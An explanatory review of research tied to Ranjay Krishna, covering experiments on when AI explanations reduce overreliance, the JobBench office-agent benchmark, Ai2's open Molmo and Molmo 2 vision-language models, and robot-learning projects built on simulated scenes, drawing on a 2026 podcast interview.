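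This account could explain the earlier results, because the AI's explanations did not save people much work. In one experiment, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, they estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed ingredients whose calories they still had to estimate.

The team needed a task whose difficulty it could control, so it chose mazes with four possible exits. Small mazes measured 10 × 10 squares, medium ones 25 × 25 and large ones 50 × 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

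The researchers recruited 731 people for five studies and reused some of their data in later comparisons.

| What the researchers varied or measured | New participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maze size, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | Highlights reduced overreliance in large mazes, with no clear effect in small or medium ones |
| Highlighted path or written directions | 170 | Less overreliance with highlights in medium and large mazes |
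| Clearer signs of a wrong path | 31 | No overreliance when the path changed colour after crossing a wall |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| Pay that people would give up for an explanation | 76 | People valued explanations more for harder mazes, and highlights more than written directions |

Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than no explanation. They contained the same path, but participants had to trace it through the maze themselves. This is some of the best evidence for the theory, because it separates the information in an explanation from the effort of using it.

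The results for the medium mazes fit less well. The team had predicted that highlights would reduce overreliance in them but found no clear effect, even though people in the last study gave up about 17 more credits, out of 100, for an explanation in a medium maze than in a small one. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough for the saving in effort to show. The complete absence of overreliance with the colour change should also be treated with caution, since only 15 people saw that version.

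The mazes made explanations unusually useful. A path drawn through a wall proves that the answer is wrong, whereas a highlighted patch on a medical scan shows which area influenced the model but not whether its diagnosis is correct. The stakes were also low, and doctors may judge differently whether checking is worth the effort. In an earlier study that the team discusses, clinicians said they had no time for explanations of individual predictions and wanted evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. The experiments therefore support explanations that make errors easy to find, which many real systems do not provide.

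### What workers want to delegate

By 2026, AI agents could work through files, search the web and produce finished documents. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests these agents on office work. Its tasks were chosen partly by what workers wanted to hand over, whereas tasks in other workplace benchmarks are usually chosen by economic value.

The team started with Workbank, a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over each of their duties. They kept occupations with an average rating above 3 out of 5, ranked them by total wages and selected 35, so economic value still influenced the choice. Reporters most wanted help checking facts across sources. In one task based on that duty, an agent compares several years of water-quality data with official guidance, identifies communities at high risk and prepares material for a story.

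Experts and AI tools produced 130 such tasks, half of them easier than the rest. The tasks average 35.6 pass-or-fail criteria each, grouped into chains of reasoning. An agent earns the points for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it, so a correct fact reached through a faulty inference earns nothing. Another AI model marks the agent's work.

The team tested 36 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools. On the harder tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 45.9%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 42.7%. Running the full set cost $210 with Opus and $44 with GPT-5.5. No model from outside those two companies reached 19%. Scores also depended on the software, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring 36.9% with one program and 30.6% with another.

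Li and colleagues contrast GPT-5.4's 38.9% on JobBench with its 83.0% on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of economically valuable work. The scores differ partly because GDPval counts how often judges rate a model's work as equal to or better than an expert's, while JobBench gives no credit for an incomplete chain. JobBench's selection process may raise agents' scores. The team kept a task only if its trial runs combined had met more than 90% of the scoring requirements, which removed work that none of the agents it tried could do.

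The authors want AI to enhance workers instead of replacing them, and they warn against using the scores to justify replacing anyone. This aim affects which tasks the benchmark includes more than how it tests them. Each agent works for up to an hour with no person to answer questions or correct it. The scores do not measure how easily a worker could find errors in the result, although the maze experiments suggest that this would affect whether anyone checked it.

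Krishna appears to have played a smaller part in JobBench than in the other three projects. He is 18th of 24 authors and is listed under the University of Washington. Yuetai Li and Yichen Feng are joint first authors, and Zixian Ma, who was first author on the ELIGN paper, is fourth.

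## Open models for vision and robotics at Ai2

In 2024, developers of open vision-language models could have a proprietary model such as OpenAI's GPT-4V describe images, then train their own model on the descriptions instead of paying people to write them. This is a form of distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) argued in *Molmo and PixMo* that the strongest open-weight models relied heavily on this shortcut, so researchers still did not know how to build a good vision-language model from scratch.

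Their alternative was Molmo (Multimodal Open Language Model), a family of models that Ai2 released with PixMo, the data used to train them. The team collected this data without using any outside vision-language model.

The Molmo paper has about 50 authors. Matt Deitke and Christopher Clark are equal first authors, Ani Kembhavi is last, and Krishna is among the senior researchers listed near the end. Krishna was the last author of the Molmo 2 paper, but according to its statement of contributions, Clark led the project and wrote much of the core training code.

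### Describing images aloud

The PixMo team collected image captions by asking people to talk about each image for 60 to 90 seconds, guided by seven questions. People who type captions tend to mention only a few obvious things, and some paste in text from a chatbot. Speaking produced more detail in less time, and each recording was evidence that a person had done the work. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model that was not given the images edited the transcripts into captions. The team collected captions for 712,000 images, with an average length of 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO, an older and widely used dataset.

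PixMo also contains 2.3 million questions that the model learns to answer by pointing. To create them, a person clicks on something in an image, describes it and then clicks on every other instance of it. Clicking is much faster than drawing boxes, as Visual Genome's workers did. Some questions are about things that are not in the image, so that the model learns not to point at something every time.

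Molmo writes each point as a pair of numbers between 0 and 100 that give its position in the image. When asked how many boats are in a harbour, it points to each boat in turn, from top to bottom and left to right, and then gives the total. On the team's own counting test, a version that pointed before counting was right 86.3% of the time, compared with 80.2% for one that gave only a number and 77.6% for one that gave the number before pointing. Accuracy was 76.3% when the researchers trained the model with the right number of points in random places, so the benefit came from locating the objects, not just from writing a longer answer.

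### How Molmo works and how well it did

Molmo processes an image in four steps:

1. A program cuts the image into overlapping square crops and adds a small copy of the whole image.
2. A vision encoder converts each crop into lists of numbers, one for each small patch.
3. A connector merges neighbouring patches and converts them into a form that a language model can process.
4. The language model combines this information with the user's question and writes an answer.

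Using several crops of an image instead of a single view raised average accuracy on 11 tests from 62.8% to 75.7%, and overlapping the crops raised it to 76.9%. Without overlap, the edge of a crop can cut through a detail such as the brand name on a bicycle.

The largest Molmo model, with 72 billion parameters, averaged 81.2% on the 11 tests. Qwen2-VL-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 79.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 78.5%. But one of the tests was the team's own counting test, on which Molmo was far ahead. Without it, Qwen2-VL averages 81.8%, Molmo 80.8%, and GPT-4o 80.4%.

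Deitke and colleagues also asked about 870 people to compare pairs of answers, and Molmo came second of 27 models, just behind GPT-4o. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models on their own questions, Molmo beat every open model but ranked below several proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team suggested that Molmo did better in their own study because many of the questions were about counting and describing images, which are its strengths. Molmo was weaker at advanced reasoning, scoring 54.1% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions, compared with GPT-4o's 69.1%.

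Avoiding distillation reduced performance only slightly. When the researchers replaced their human captions with GPT-4o's captions of the same images, average accuracy rose from 76.9% to 77.5%. The advantages of human captions are therefore independence from proprietary models and what other researchers can learn from the method.

The 72-billion-parameter model is not fully open, because it is built on Alibaba's Qwen2 language model, whose training data is not public. The team also made a version with fully public training data by combining Ai2's OLMo with an open vision encoder called MetaCLIP.

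### Molmo 2 and video

*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang et al., 2026) extended the approach to video and sets of images. Zixian Ma co-led the work on the video data. For the captions, people described short clips aloud and then summarised the whole video. The original Molmo described individual frames, and a language model merged all these descriptions into captions averaging 924 words. For pointing, people found the frame in which something appeared or happened and clicked on its location. With this data, Molmo 2 can answer a question such as "How many times does the robot grasp the red block?" by marking the time and place of each grasp. It can also track an object through a video.

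The team again avoided training on proprietary models' descriptions of images or video, but it did use a proprietary model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to draft answers to people's questions about videos. Claude based the drafts on captions written by an early version of Molmo 2. People then accepted the drafts or had Claude revise them.

The table compares the main results. The pointing score, F1, combines the share of a model's points that are correct with the share of targets it finds.

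| Model | Availability | Average of 15 video tests | Average on long videos | Pointing in video (F1) | Rank in human preference, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 71.2 | 80.4 | 13.0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Proprietary | 70.0 | 78.8 | 20.0 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 70.6 | 76.3 | 4.1 | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Open weights | 59.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Molmo 2, 8B | Open weights, data and code; built on Qwen3 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 38.4 | 5 |
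| Molmo 2, 7B | Open weights, data and code; built on OLMo | 59.7 | 59.2 | 35.8 | 9 |

Molmo 2 has a large lead in pointing, but the team built that test from its own data, and it has only 181 examples. The model's weaker performance on long videos matters more for general use. It processes at most 384 frames, or one every 1.6 seconds of a ten-minute video. Clark and colleagues attribute the weakness to limited computing power and a shortage of open training data for videos longer than ten minutes.

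These comparisons date from around the end of 2025, and Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models. In late 2026, the best open-weight models overall come from Chinese developers and trail the leading proprietary ones by some months. Unlike most open-weight models, Molmo 2 is fully open.

### Why small errors matter to a robot

A robot also has to locate objects, and Krishna's group at Ai2 built on the Molmo models to control robots. He discussed this work with the journalist Brian Heater in Automated's podcast interview *Ranjay Krishna on Why Robots Still Fail in the Real World* (2026). He said that a robot's action changes the scene in which it has to act next, whereas a language model's answer does not change the question. Even a model that is about 90% accurate at any one moment becomes much less reliable over five or ten minutes, because its errors compound.

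Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of success at each step of a ten-step task, regardless of what happened before. Its chance of completing all ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To complete the task 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99% at each step.

Recovering from errors can achieve the same result. If the robot notices each failure and can retry the step once with the same odds, it fails the step only when both attempts fail. The success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.1² = 99%, and the chance of completing the task rises to about 90%. In practice, a second try is often harder because the first may have broken the glass or knocked it out of reach.

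### Planning a path before moving

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces commands for a robot. Most such models go directly from one to the other. Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MolmoAct*, with Krishna as last author, added two intermediate steps:

1. **Depth.** The model produces 100 tokens that summarise how far away the parts of the scene are.
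2. **Path.** It marks up to five points on the image, from the current position of the robot's gripper to where the gripper should finish.
3. **Action.** It produces the next movement command.

Each step uses the results of the earlier ones:

P(depth, path, action | image, instruction) = P(depth | image, instruction) × P(path | image, instruction, depth) × P(action | image, instruction, depth, path)

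Existing recordings of robots do not include these depth summaries or paths, so the team had to add them. It used a separate depth-estimation program to produce the depth summaries. To produce the paths, it gave Molmo every frame of a recording with the instruction "point to the robot gripper" and joined the points. A user can see the planned path on the image or draw a different one for the robot to follow, which is often clearer than an instruction such as "move a bit to the left".

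On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, MolmoAct succeeded 86.6% of the time, compared with 85.5% for π0-FAST, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. Its lead was larger on the longest tasks, where it succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 60.2% for π0-FAST. The team also tested both models on real robots after training them on 50 human demonstrations of each task. MolmoAct scored an average of 10 percentage points higher with one arm and 22.7 points higher with two, on a measure that counts partial progress and not just completed tasks.

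Over two months, five full-time operators also collected 10,689 demonstrations with a real robot arm in homes and on tabletops. Training on these demonstrations improved performance by an average of 5.5%. A successor, *MolmoAct2*, appeared in May 2026, after Krishna had left Ai2.

### Generating 230,000 places to practise

Simulation is a cheaper source of practice, but robots trained in it often do worse in the real world, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap. Simulators only approximate forces and materials, so a robot trained in one may grip a real glass too tightly. Krishna told Heater that Ai2 was betting on another explanation for the gap, that simulated environments lack the variety of real ones.

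*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026), again with Krishna as last author, presents about 230,000 indoor scenes. Programs following fixed rules created slightly more than half of them, and designers made 120 by hand. A language model helped generate the other 110,000, which include museums, art studios and cat cafés. In the interview, Krishna described the process for a conference room. The language model lists the objects the room would contain, and software finds 3D models of them in a library. The language model then generates constraints, such as where a chair belongs relative to a table, and an optimisation program finds a layout that satisfies them.

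A room that looks right may still be useless for practice if its drawers are stuck or its cups slide off the table. The team therefore ran each scene for about 20 simulated seconds to let the objects settle, then applied four tests:

- **Stability:** objects must stay still when nothing touches them.
- **Intersection:** objects must not overlap.
- **Lifting:** an upward force must raise a movable object by at least 5 cm.
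- **Opening:** doors, drawers and similar parts must move through at least 70% of their range.

When an object fails or blocks another, the software usually removes the movable object responsible. Most pass rates were above 93%, but the language-model scenes had a pass rate of only about 65% on the opening test, mainly because of their layouts. Krishna said the team also checked manually whether environments looked realistic.

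Kim and colleagues tested whether the scenes predict real performance by comparing several robot models' success rates in simulation and in reality. The correlation was 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This strongly supports using the scenes to compare models, though a robot's success rate in a real kitchen may still differ from its rate in a simulated one.

### Training robots only in simulation

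Krishna's team next used the scenes to train robots, in a project called MolmoBot. The simulator has the position and shape of every object, along with 42 million tested ways to grasp them, so a scripted planner can produce demonstrations without a human operator. According to *MolmoB0T* (2026), the team generated 1.7 million demonstrations. At the pace of the MolmoAct collection, the same five operators would have needed more than 26 years to produce that many.

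The software varied the lighting, surfaces, friction and camera positions. Krishna said the resulting robots could cope with a loose camera, which would be hard to teach with a camera fixed to a real robot. The demonstrations also included failures followed by new attempts, and training gave these retries extra weight, which directly addresses compounding errors.

MolmoBot combines a small version of Molmo 2 with a second network that produces 16 movements at a time. The robot carries out eight of them before the model processes new camera images. The researchers tested it on picking up and putting down objects in four real settings, with 120 trials per model. MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of trials without training on real robot data. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded in 39.2%.

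The paper attributes this gap to the data, but that explanation is only partly convincing. The researchers also trained a model with the same design as π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, on their simulated demonstrations. It reached 46.5% and clearly beat the original π0, which is good evidence for the value of the simulated data. But MolmoBot scored 33 points higher than this retrained model after learning from the same collection of demonstrations, so much of its lead must come from its design or its earlier training on images and video.

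Opening doors was harder. In nine real trials, a mobile robot grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice, though hardware faults interfered. In simulation, the version trained only on doors opened them 77.7% of the time. Krishna was correct in the interview that simulation-trained robots could open doors in the real world, but they could not yet do so reliably.

The team's tests of what made the data useful give little support to Krishna's emphasis on variety. Performance at picking up objects rose as demonstrations increased from 10,000 to 50,000. Adding types of object helped in simulation but soon stopped helping in the real world. Adding environments while holding the number of demonstrations constant had little effect. These tests covered only one simple skill, and each environment already contained several rooms. Even so, there is much stronger evidence that simulation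 can train a useful robot than that the training requires hundreds of thousands of different environments.

### The case for real-world data

Krishna said Physical Intelligence had argued a few months earlier that simulation was not viable and that developers had to collect far more data from real robots. Heater said the company also thought others overestimated how difficult this was. Krishna described a laborious process in which operators have to learn to control a robot remotely and move in ways that feel unnatural. But he acknowledged that the company's approach was going well and that its models were widely used.

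Real data has a clear advantage for anything hard to simulate. MolmoBot's simulated training covers rigid objects and objects with hinges or sliding parts, but not soft materials. MolmoAct could learn to fold a towel because people had demonstrated it on a real robot. Krishna said that factory robots already produce plenty of real data, but that much of it is repetitive. Homes would provide more useful data, but robots are not yet good or safe enough to work in them.

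The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Krishna also wants robots to learn from their mistakes in the real world. "By no means do we think simulation alone will be the solution," he told Heater. The MolmoBot paper likewise says that reliable use may require data from the place where a robot will work. It suggests using simulation for the interactions that are easy to simulate and having people collect data on the rest. The practical question is then how much real data a robot still needs after training in simulation, which the experiments do not settle.

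### Should robots think in language?

Krishna is more critical of the language models inside most robot systems, including his team's. He told Heater he would bet that this design was "completely wrong", because the body does not need words or symbols to act. He cited the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who argued that people perceive things partly through what their bodies can do with them, so that they see a chair as something to sit on before they see it as an object called "chair". Krishna wants models that go directly from sensors to actions, and his university lab is exploring them.

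MolmoAct goes partway in this direction. Its intermediate steps are depths and paths instead of sentences, because describing a movement in words loses much of the spatial detail. But a language model still produces these steps, and both MolmoAct and MolmoBot take instructions in words.

The MolmoBot results also suggest a reason to keep language in the system. The robot picked up kinds of objects missing from its robot training about as well as familiar ones. The researchers suggest that the vision-language model's earlier training may explain this. A model without that training would need another way to connect a request for a mug with a mug it has never handled. Krishna's argument is stronger for controlling movement than for understanding what a person wants.

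### The case for open research

Krishna gave Heater three reasons for releasing models, data and code. Other scientists can reproduce the results, which he considers the only way to gain confidence in them. Researchers without large budgets can study questions they otherwise couldn't. Open releases also replace some of what companies used to provide. Until about five years ago, he said, companies such as Google and Meta published most of their research, so everyone could build on it. They have since become more secretive, and he believes this is slowing progress in AI.

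The MolmoBot paper shows why the first reason matters. It reports results that count against the importance of varied environments and comes with the tools to check them. The claim about slower progress is harder to test, because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved if companies had kept publishing.

The interview came out on 1 April 2026, days after the news that Krishna was joining Microsoft. He had recorded it in March and spoke as a member of Ai2, so he gave no reason for the move. He told the trade publication AIwire, as quoted in Sentinel Assam's *Assam's Ranjay Krishna named among world's people to watch in AI*, that the question was not only whether researchers could build something but also whether they could make it reliable and useful.

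His move to Microsoft is harder to reconcile with his argument for openness. He valued Ai2 because it had more resources than a university and published everything it built. Microsoft has far more computing power, but the models it announced in June 2026 were less open than Ai2's.
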